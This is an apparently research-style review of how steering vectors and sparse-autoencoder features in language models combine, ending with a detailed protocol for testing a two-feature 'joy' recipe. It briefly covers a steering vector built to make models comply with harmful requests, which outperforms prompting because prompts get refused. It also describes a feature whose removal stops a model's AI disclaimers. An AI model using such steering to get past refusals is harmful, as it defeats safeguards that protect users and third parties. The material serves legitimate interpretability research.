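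|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.73 | 0.776 | 0.422 |
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.757 | 0.365 |
| Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.586 | 0.293 |
| Myopia | 0.028 | 0.571 | 0.223 |

Interference falls as the cosine falls, but with addition, nearly three quarters of it remains when the cosine is near zero. Some of the remainder may be general damage, since the partner was steered at strengths up to twice the normal range.

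Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, make the strongest case that the angle matters. They steered two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (14 and 32 billion). They built averaged vectors for the language of the answer, for complying with harmful requests (jailbreaking) and for conciseness, and scaled each to length one. Language worked best at an early layer and the other two nearer the middle, so they added each vector where it had worked well alone. In the smaller Llama model, they used layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the other two. As in the earlier work with separate layers, the method requires no training and relies on the settings found for each vector alone still working when the vectors are combined.

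For comparison, they put the same requirements in the prompt. They scored both methods with the harmonic mean of each trait's score and a rating of the answer's relevance, so one low value makes the overall score low. Steering language and jailbreaking together beat prompting on average in all four models. Steering language and conciseness together generally scored below prompting, and the results varied more across languages.

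Kang and colleagues connect this difference to the angles between the vectors. All three pairs were close to orthogonal, but language and conciseness had a slight positive cosine in late layers. They conjecture, from what they call preliminary evidence, that orthogonality may be necessary for vectors to combine. In the larger Qwen model, for example, adding the jailbreak vector hurt language steering only for German and Russian, the two languages with the highest late-layer cosine.

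There are reasons to doubt the explanation. The language and conciseness vectors overlap in late layers, but the researchers added both in earlier layers, where their cosine similarity was near zero. Prompting is also an inconsistent baseline, because models readily follow a request to be brief but often refuse harmful requests however the prompt is worded. This may be why steering with all three vectors together beat prompting in every model, even though the three included language and conciseness.

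Measuring conciseness in tokens also complicates the results, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Kang and colleagues suspect that the late-layer overlap partly reflects the length of the token sequence. Their example of a successful concise German answer, about vaccines, is ungrammatical, so an answer can pass the test without being in good German.

If the vectors in the worked example are orthogonal (a cosine of 0), they no longer overlap, and the shift along each is exactly 1, whatever the strength of the other. But this describes only the stream at the steered layer. The perceptron unit in the earlier example, which responds only when two features together push its input past a threshold, works just as well with orthogonal features, as long as it reads from both.

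Even without such a unit, orthogonal vectors can weaken each other. The layers of Llama and Qwen models rescale the stream to a standard size before they process it. Suppose the stream is 10 long and a researcher adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. After rescaling to length one, the component along that vector is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.447.$$

A second vector of length 5, at right angles to both, makes the total longer and reduces this to $5/\sqrt{150} \approx 0.408$. The first trait loses about 9% of its signal even though the vectors don't overlap.

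### Training the vectors and their strengths

Several methods use training to avoid interference. MAT-Steer, from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learns a vector $\theta_t$ for each trait and a gate that decides how much of it to add at each token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_t \sigma(w_t\cdot h + b_t)\,\theta_t.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a gate can leave a token almost unchanged. The method then rescales the result to the original length of the stream.

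The main training objective makes the steered activity from bad answers resemble the activity from good ones. Three penalties accompany it. One keeps the gates near zero on answers that are already good, another keeps the gates sparse on bad answers so that few vectors act on the same token, and the last discourages overlap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \sum_{t \neq t'}\left(\frac{\theta_t\cdot\theta_{t'}}{\lVert\theta_t\rVert\,\lVert\theta_{t'}\rVert}\right)^2.$$

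MAT-Steer still adds vectors, but it assumes only that they combine well if they rarely act together and point in different directions. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test. It beat every fine-tuning and steering method Nguyen and colleagues compared it with. Each test measures one trait, so these results mainly show that steering for three traits at once can improve each of them. They don't show how often a single answer is truthful, non-toxic and unbiased.

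Removing the orthogonality penalty lowered the truthfulness score by 2.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the sparsity penalty and 4.6 for the penalty that protects good answers. Choosing where to steer seems to have mattered more than keeping the vectors at right angles.

Other groups have had trouble reproducing MAT-Steer. Ogasawara and colleagues could not recreate its data split, and their unsteered model already scored 89% on the toxicity test. They used the instruction-tuned version of the model, which may explain part of the difference.

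Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, found MAT-Steer hard to tune, and its second trait often had little visible effect. Their own method keeps averaged vectors fixed and trains only the gates. At every layer $\ell$, it adds

$$\sum_a \alpha_\ell^{(a)} d_\ell^{(a)}, \qquad \alpha_\ell^{(a)} = w_\ell^{(a)}\cdot h_\ell + b_\ell^{(a)},$$

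where $d_\ell^{(a)}$ is the vector for trait $a$. These gates have no upper or lower limit, so they can subtract a vector as well as add it. Training makes the model more likely to write example answers that have the wanted traits. For combinations, the researchers start from gates trained on single traits and then train them together, with all the vectors active. This drops the assumption that a strength learned alone will still be right in company.

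The tests covered nine models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and paired nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as formal, humorous or truthful writing. The scores are harmonic means like those in the study by Kang and colleagues, averaged over all 126 pairs and nine models.

| Method | What is trained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gates | Both gates together, on the pair | 82.5 |
| Sequential gates | Second gate, with the first one active | 78.3 |
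| Prompting | Nothing | 72.4 |
| Independent gates | Each gate on its own trait | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | Nothing | 49.6 |
| ORBIT (rotates the activity) | Nothing | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | A classifier of traits | 43.2 |

K-Steering departs furthest from fixed directions. As Gurgurov and colleagues describe it, the method trains one nonlinear classifier to recognize several traits in a model's activity and steers with the classifier's gradients. If $S(h)$ is the classifier's score for the wanted traits, a step of this kind has the form

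$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla_h S(h),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The direction depends on the current activity, so the method doesn't need the traits' effects to add. It assumes instead that activity the classifier recognizes as formal German will make the model write formal German. That can fail, because a step may exploit the classifier's mistakes without changing what later layers do. The low score comes from a rival group's test, though Gurgurov and colleagues say that it is consistent with the original results.

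Both methods that beat prompting were trained on examples of the exact combination they were tested on. Their results show that suitable strengths exist for most pairs, even with fixed vectors, but not that a researcher can find these strengths by testing each trait alone. The independent gates, which rely on such tests, scored 17.7 points lower than the joint ones. But the learned combinations were not closely tied to their training text, since the joint gates also worked in six languages that the researchers had not used to build them, even though the behaviour vectors came only from English.

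Joint training also preserved more knowledge. Two unsteered Llama models averaged 70.7% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Steering two traits lowered the average to 63.9% with joint gates and 41.6% with constant strengths.

In Llama 3.1 8B, independently trained gates had the same sign at 71% of layer and token positions. After joint training this fell to 39%, so at most positions one vector was added and the other subtracted. The answers still had both traits. This would be surprising if each vector contributed its trait in proportion to its coefficient, and it suggests that the gates also use the vectors to correct each other's effects.

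Gurgurov and colleagues think that joint training reduces cancellation between the vectors, because the length of the combined vector divided by the sum of the separate lengths rose from 0.765 to 0.793. But two equally long vectors at right angles have a ratio of 0.71 without cancelling, and if one is three times as long as the other, the ratio is 0.79. The small rise could therefore just mean that the strengths became less equal. The vectors had low cosines to begin with, which supports the broader conclusion that well-separated directions are not enough and the strengths also have to suit the combination.

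### Tokens that combine behaviours

Radevski and colleagues train a new input token for each behaviour instead of adding vectors to the residual stream partway through the model. Each token is trained so that, for example, a prompt ending in the token for French has the same effect as one ending in the instruction to answer in French. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and minimizes the difference between its predictions for the two prompts.

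They then freeze these tokens and train a composition token that goes between two behaviour tokens. They train it on pairs of behaviours, so that the model responds as it would to both instructions. A penalty keeps it at right angles to the behaviour tokens so that it doesn't copy one of them. Because the tokens are side by side in the prompt, the model can combine them through attention, and their effects don't have to add.

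The study covers 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as language, word count and capitalization. The composition token was trained without four of them. The table gives the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that met every requirement when a combination included at least one of these four.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Added steering vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour tokens alone | 62.1% | 33.2% |
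| With the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| With the composition token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Composition token and instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The composition token did better than instructions on combinations of behaviours it had not been trained on, including sets of three, even though it was trained only on pairs. Among these methods, this is the best evidence that a model can reuse a general way of combining behaviours. However, the advantage depends on the model. For two behaviours on Llama 3 8B, the tokens scored 67.0%, instructions 67.8%, and both together 76.3%.

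The near-zero result for added vectors is weak evidence about addition in general. The judge rated the quality of those answers at 1.1 out of 5, so the steering had broken the text. Vectors are also poorly suited to a limit such as 70 to 90 words, because stronger steering should keep making the answer longer or shorter rather than hold it within the range.

The order of the behaviour tokens matters too. Swapping two of them changed the success rate by an average of 25.3 percentage points without the composition token and 5.3 with it. Adding vectors at one layer gives the same result in any order, so the model must be doing something other than adding the tokens' effects.

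### Several features for one concept

The opposite problem arises when several features seem to represent the same thing. One experiment tried to make Llama 3.1 8B refer to the Eiffel Tower in every answer. LLM judges scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and read fluently. The best strength for a single SAE feature was about half the typical norm of the residual stream. The useful range was narrow, since weaker steering had no visible effect and stronger steering produced repetitive nonsense. Clamping the feature led to more mentions of the tower than adding it did, without lowering the other scores.

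The experimenters then found 19 features that clearly referred to the tower, spread over several layers. They steered with two and then eight of them, using an automated search to choose the strengths. The extra features made the answers slightly more fluent and better at following instructions, but the answers mentioned the tower slightly less often. Overall, steering with eight features worked only marginally better than steering with one.

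The search may have missed the best strengths, because the judges' scores were noisy and eight coefficients allow many combinations. The features may also have been redundant. Two of them, in layers 15 and 19, responded to several of the same texts, so steering with the layer 15 feature may already have activated the one in layer 19. Steering with only the layer 15 feature and measuring the other would test this. If the layer 19 feature also activates, adding it mostly increases the steering strength. The excitement and reverence features in the recipe for joy are less likely to be redundant, since each produces a different kind of scene when steered alone.

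## How to tell a genuine combination from overlapping side effects

Steering Llama with either the excitement feature or the reverent-grateful feature alone may make its scenes slightly more joyful, but not enough to pass a yes/no test for joy. Steering with both would then add the two small side effects, and the total could pass the test even if the features don't interact. The combination might also have worked because it steers more strongly than either feature alone, because the judges made mistakes, or because one of several attempts passed by chance. These explanations predict different results, so experiments can distinguish them.

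### Side effects that add up

Measuring side effects properly requires texts whose properties are all known. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar that controls voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. The researchers trained several kinds of SAE on the activity of two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, as the models processed these sentences. In some training sets, two properties tended to occur together, such as positive sentiment and science.

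Most of the features activated for only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. A classifier kept improving as it was allowed to use more features, up to about ten.

Steering gave a different picture. For each property, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. Classifiers on the model's last layer then measured how much every property had changed. If $\Delta_i(j)$ is the change in the log-probability of property $j$ when the researcher steers with the feature for property $i$, the selectivity of that feature is

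$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i(i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta_i(j)|},$$

where the sum covers the seven to nine properties that belong to the other three concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve settings they report. At 0.3, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. A few features were much more selective than this. Correlations in the SAE's training data made little difference, so they don't explain the side effects.

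Mueller and colleagues then steered with two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the separate effects. On a log-odds scale, the sums predicted the joint effects with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. They call such features disjoint, meaning that the features act on separate subspaces. They distinguish this from independence, in which steering one concept does not affect the others.

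A small example shows why separate subspaces don't guarantee selective effects. Let $a$ and $b$ be directions of length one at right angles, and suppose that later layers compute joy as

$$F(h) = 0.3\,(a\cdot h) + 0.3\,(b\cdot h).$$

Adding $a$ or $b$ alone raises joy by 0.3, and adding both raises it by 0.6. The two directions have no overlap, but the later layers read joy from both.

Additive effects are weaker evidence of separate subspaces. If the score is linear, adding the same vector twice doubles its effect, so two identical directions would also pass the test for disjointness. A few pairs can also interact even when $R^2$ is high, just as they can when the residual is small in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The classifiers also measured the model's activity rather than the text it produced.

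Still, the study makes overlapping side effects a very plausible explanation for joy. If most features affect concepts other than their own, the excitement and reverence features could easily both affect joy. The test is whether steering with both adds more joy than the sum of their separate effects.

### The choice of scale

The meaning of "more than the total" depends on the scale. Suppose a judge calls 2% of unsteered scenes joyful, and steering with either feature alone raises this to 10%. On the probability scale, each feature adds eight percentage points, so both together should give 18% if their effects add.

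If the effects add in log-odds instead, the prediction is about twice as high. The odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and additivity in log-odds means that

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} + \log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the unsteered rate. Each feature alone multiplies the odds by about 5.4, from 0.020 to 0.111. Both together multiply them by about 5.4 twice, which gives odds of 0.605 and a probability of 38%.

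An experiment that found 25% for the pair would therefore show reinforcement on one scale and interference on the other. Mueller and colleagues prefer log-odds because they have no upper or lower limit, so effects are more likely to add near 0% and 100%. Log-odds also suit language models because adding a fixed amount to a token's logit multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. But joy is a property of a whole scene rather than of one token, so log-odds may not be the right scale for it. A researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

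There is one pattern that no choice of scale can explain away. If each feature alone leaves the score exactly at the baseline, then for any increasing transformation $f$,

$$f(g_{AB}) - f(g_A) - f(g_B) + f(g_0) = f(g_{AB}) - f(g_0),$$

which is positive whenever the pair does anything to raise the score. The strongest evidence for a joint-only effect is therefore a precise measurement showing that neither feature does anything for joy alone. This takes many scenes. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about 140 scenes in each condition, with one verdict per scene. Presa and Oliveira used two or three.

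### Thresholds and panels of judges

Majority voting makes an additive effect look even more like a joint-only one. If each of five judges independently votes for joy with probability $p$, the chance of at least three votes is

$$P(p) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

The table applies this rule to the rates from the last example.

| | Neither | One feature | Both, if probabilities add | Both, if log-odds add |
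|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge votes for joy | 2% | 10% | 18% | 38% |
| At least three of five do | 0.01% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 28% |

With three scenes per condition, a single feature would get no passes about 97% of the time, while the pair would pass at least once about 62% of the time if the features' effects on the log-odds add. The effect would then seem to require both features, even though each one multiplies the odds of a vote for joy by 5.4 whether or not the other is present.

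The joy recipe got all 15 votes, so its true rate must be much higher than 38%, but this doesn't rule out an additive explanation. Suppose the pair's true rate is 95% and the unsteered rate is 2%. If log-odds add and the two features contribute equally, each needs a rate of only about 38% alone, or roughly six votes out of 15. Presa and Oliveira required 11 votes to confirm a recipe, so they would have counted six as a failure. But if the reverent feature alone adds nothing, an additive explanation requires excitement alone to reach 95%, which would have passed easily. The missing vote counts for the single features would therefore help considerably to show whether the effect is additive.

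These calculations assume that judges err independently, and they don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 human annotators per item. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

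where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and panels of five were worth about two. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found lower average correlations, between 0.13 and 0.28, in panels of at least five judges. By the same formula, five such judges are worth about 2.4 to 3.3 votes.

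Neither study tested judgments of emotion, but there is no obvious reason to expect judges to be more independent there. In the joy result, correlation between judges makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a scene is joyful. But it also makes the majority rule less misleading, because if all five judges always voted alike, the pass rates would be 10% for one feature and 38% for both.

### Steering harder

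If the directions are at right angles, the combined vector has a length of about 9.2 for joy and $\sqrt{10^2 + 6^2 + 5^2} \approx 12.7$ for adoration. Presa and Oliveira tested the excitement feature alone only at strength 8 and the reverent feature alone only at 4.5, so a fair comparison would also test each at 9.2. That slightly increases the strength of the excitement feature and about doubles that of the reverent feature.

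One feature can produce a new kind of text when a researcher changes only its strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that they had connected with disclaimers about being an AI. At a coefficient of −200, the model stopped giving disclaimers and spoke as a collective "we", and the text remained coherent by all of their measures. In Presa and Oliveira's study, a Llama feature produced aesthetic appreciation in all three scenes at a strength of 8 and confusion in all three at 14. A researcher who had reached the higher strength by adding a second feature might have attributed the confusion to the combination.

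Matching the length does not rule out an additive effect, however. Suppose that excitement and reverence each raise joy by one point per unit of strength. The recipe then raises joy by 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 points, while excitement alone at 9.2 raises it by only 9.2. With a pass mark of 12, only the recipe would pass. Excitement alone would match the recipe at a strength of 12.5, so a researcher should test each feature at increasing strengths until the text breaks down. If the text breaks down before 12.5, graded ratings at lower strengths can still show whether excitement alone was already raising joy.

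Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a length-matched control to study a joint effect of three features in Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B, which they link to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three left the grammatical structure of these texts but filled it with placeholder words. Because the three directions overlap slightly, the combined vector was about 955 long, and its length alone might have caused the damage. To test this, they also steered with random vectors of length 1,000. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts (9.7%) with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) with random vectors, so the direction mattered as well as the length.

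This is good evidence of a joint effect, but it differs from the claim about joy. If a task fails only when all three features are missing, any one of them may be enough for it, whereas joy is supposed to require both of its features. The combined vector was also longer than the average length of the model's residual stream while it wrote (about 840), so subtracting it can push the activity far in the opposite direction instead of merely removing the features.

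A random vector is also a weak control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for carrying out a task with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82 on the study's scale, and the four alternatives had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three structured vectors not made for the task had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. If a reverent feature works better than a random vector as the partner in a combination, this shows only that not every partner works equally well. To find out whether reverence matters, a researcher has to replace the reverent feature with other meaningful features.

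### Mistakes by the judges

As a control, Presa and Oliveira steered Llama with a feature picked without regard to its meaning, and the panel classified the result as confusion in six of seven runs. The text was incoherent, and confusion was the closest of the twelve emotions the panel could choose from. Without this control, they would have catalogued the feature as an emotion. The result also suggests that the change from aesthetic appreciation to confusion at a strength of 14 was a breakdown in the text rather than a second emotion.

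Judges can also choose an emotion because the text contains words for it, even when the text is incoherent or repetitive. When Presa and Oliveira steered Gemma toward envy at a strength of 1,600, it produced words for envy without a coherent story, and the judges chose envy. Gemma's anger feature made it repeat the English word "angry" in response to French, Spanish and German prompts, and the judges chose anger. Presa and Oliveira used two random features in each validation run and acknowledge that a proper baseline would need about 50.

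The wording of the question also matters. Gemma's total for the 15 later emotions rose from 3 to 11 when judges were asked whether a scene could "plausibly evoke" the emotion, not whether it "primarily expresses" it, although Presa and Oliveira also tried more strengths for the softer question. Llama's total fell only from 14, including the two combinations, to 13. The judges also agreed more about Gemma's scenes on the softer question. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 for the stricter question and 0.53 for the softer one.

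The reverent feature may only calm scenes that were already joyful. Judges asked whether a scene is "primarily" joyful would then reject it until joy became the main emotion. Rating joy, excitement and reverence separately from 0 to 10 would reveal this, because the joy rating would stay the same when the feature is added.

Automatic coherence checks, which usually look for repeated loops and abnormal length, can miss damage too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that these checks detected no degeneration in some conditions where vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. They also measured the probability the original model assigned to the steered text, but genuine changes of style tended to score worse on this measure. Random vectors of matched length also reduced vocabulary variety, by about a third.

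### Picking the winner

Presa and Oliveira tried five recipes each for joy and adoration and reported the best. Suppose that five recipes each have an even chance of producing the target emotion in any scene. The chance that at least one succeeds in all three of its scenes is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\right)^5 \approx 49\%.$$

So a perfect score for the best of five mediocre recipes would not be surprising. Joy succeeded in nine out of nine scenes across three strengths, which has about a 1% chance of happening by luck on the same assumptions. But that figure treats the nine scenes as independent, and they may not be, because the study's three-scene runs reuse the same random seeds.

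Presa and Oliveira use a different calculation to argue that their catalogue as a whole is not due to chance. If five judges each pick at random from 15 emotions, the target gets at least three votes only 0.27% of the time. That figure is correct, but the main risk is that the judges share the same mistake, as they did with the incoherent text. The calculation also doesn't account for the number of features and strengths tried before one passed.

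Adding votes doesn't help with any of this if they all concern the same few texts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares tests that count every vote as an observation with tests that count each pair of responses once, and shows that the choice can change the statistical conclusion. Tests of the joy recipe should count each scene as one observation. Scenes written from the same prompt are not fully independent either, so the number of different prompts matters more than the number of votes.

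Choosing a recipe on one set of prompts and testing it on another guards against selection bias. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this for SAE features, using 60% of its text data to train the SAE, 20% to score the features and 20% to test their consequences. A recipe for an emotion needs the same separation, and its test should use new random seeds as well as new prompts.

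### A test protocol

To test joy, a researcher would start with the existing recipe and fix it in advance, along with the scale, the pass mark and the number of scenes. The table lists the main conditions. The lengths are calculated on the assumption that the directions are at right angles, which the researcher should check.

| Steering | Coefficients | Total length | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
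| None | 0 | 0 | Baseline |
| Excitement | 8 | 8 | Separate effect |
| Reverence | 4.5 | 4.5 | Separate effect |
| Excitement and reverence | 8 and 4.5 | 9.2 | Joint effect |
| Excitement, lengthened | 9.2 | 9.2 | Greater strength |
| Reverence, lengthened | 9.2 | 9.2 | Greater strength |
| Excitement and a random vector | 8 and 4.5 | 9.2 | Any disturbance |
| Excitement and another voice | 8 and 4.5 | 9.2 | Reverence in particular |
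| Excitement and calmness | 8 and 4.5 | 9.2 | Toned-down excitement |

The first four rows are all the subsets of two features. Adoration has three features and so eight subsets, and the effect that requires all three is

$$g_{ABC} - g_{AB} - g_{AC} - g_{BC} + g_A + g_B + g_C - g_0.$$

Each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so for larger sets a researcher can test only a sample of them and fit a pairwise model, as Ma and colleagues do.

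The researcher would then repeat the four basic conditions over a grid of strengths, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 for each feature. This would show whether either feature alone produces joy, and whether the joint effect holds over a reasonable range of strengths or appears at only one point. Some combinations in the grid have about the same length but different proportions of the two features, so comparing them would show how much of the reverence feature is needed to produce joy.

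The test should use many random partners, perhaps 50, because any one could be unusual. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses a similar control, adding noise 0.6 times as long as a feature's own vector. A random partner of length 4.5 is 0.56 times as long as the excitement vector. Adding it therefore turns the vector away from excitement by the same angle as adding the reverent feature does, but in a direction with no known meaning.

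Llama's dictionary contains good candidates for the swapped partners. Presa and Oliveira found ten other first-person voices and three features for calmness. They also found a second excitement feature, more connected with anticipation. If joy really is made of excitement and reverence, combining this second feature with reverence should also produce joy, at least to some extent.

Raters should score every scene for all the emotions on the list, which would show whether a recipe produces joy in particular or makes every emotion more intense. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) suggests two further measures: whether steering has the same effect in different contexts, and how widely it changes the activity of other features. The study predicted both from simple statistics of a feature, but the useful statistics depended on the model and the dictionary,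 so a researcher would have to measure this recipe's side effects directly. Coherence checks should include how varied the vocabulary is. Incoherent scenes should count as failures, because dropping them would favour recipes that ruin most scenes but do well on the rest.

Human readers should rate at least a sample of the scenes without knowing how the researchers steered the model. Presa and Oliveira propose about 50 readers, each given around 30 pairs of steered and unsteered texts, and a kappa of at least 0.6 between the readers and the panel. The final comparison would use fresh prompts and seeds, with around 140 scenes per condition. The nine conditions in the table would need about 1,260 scenes, or 6,300 votes from five judges. The original study used more, roughly 8,000 judge calls.

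Each explanation predicts its own pattern of results.

| Explanation | Features alone | Pair | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater strength | One produces joy when lengthened | Produces joy | Random partners work about as well as reverence |
| Side effects that add | Each raises the joy rating | Raises it by the sum, on the chosen scale | Other partners help as much as they raise joy alone |
| Judge error | Little joy for human readers | Judges report joy, but human readers do not | Some random features also get votes |
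| Lucky selection | No clear pattern | Effect shrinks on fresh prompts | Other recipes do about as well |
| Accident of one vector | No joy | Produces joy, perhaps at only a few strengths | Similar features fail in the recipe |
| Genuine combination | No joy at any strength with coherent text | Produces joy over a range of strengths, on fresh prompts and for human readers | Similar features work, but random partners do not |

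The results may well be mixed. If each feature raises joy slightly on its own but the pair raises it by clearly more than the sum of the two effects, the features reinforce each other, but the effect isn't unique to the combination. If calmness works as well as reverence when paired with excitement, the combination could still be genuine, but joy in Llama would be closer to toned-down excitement than to excitement plus reverence.
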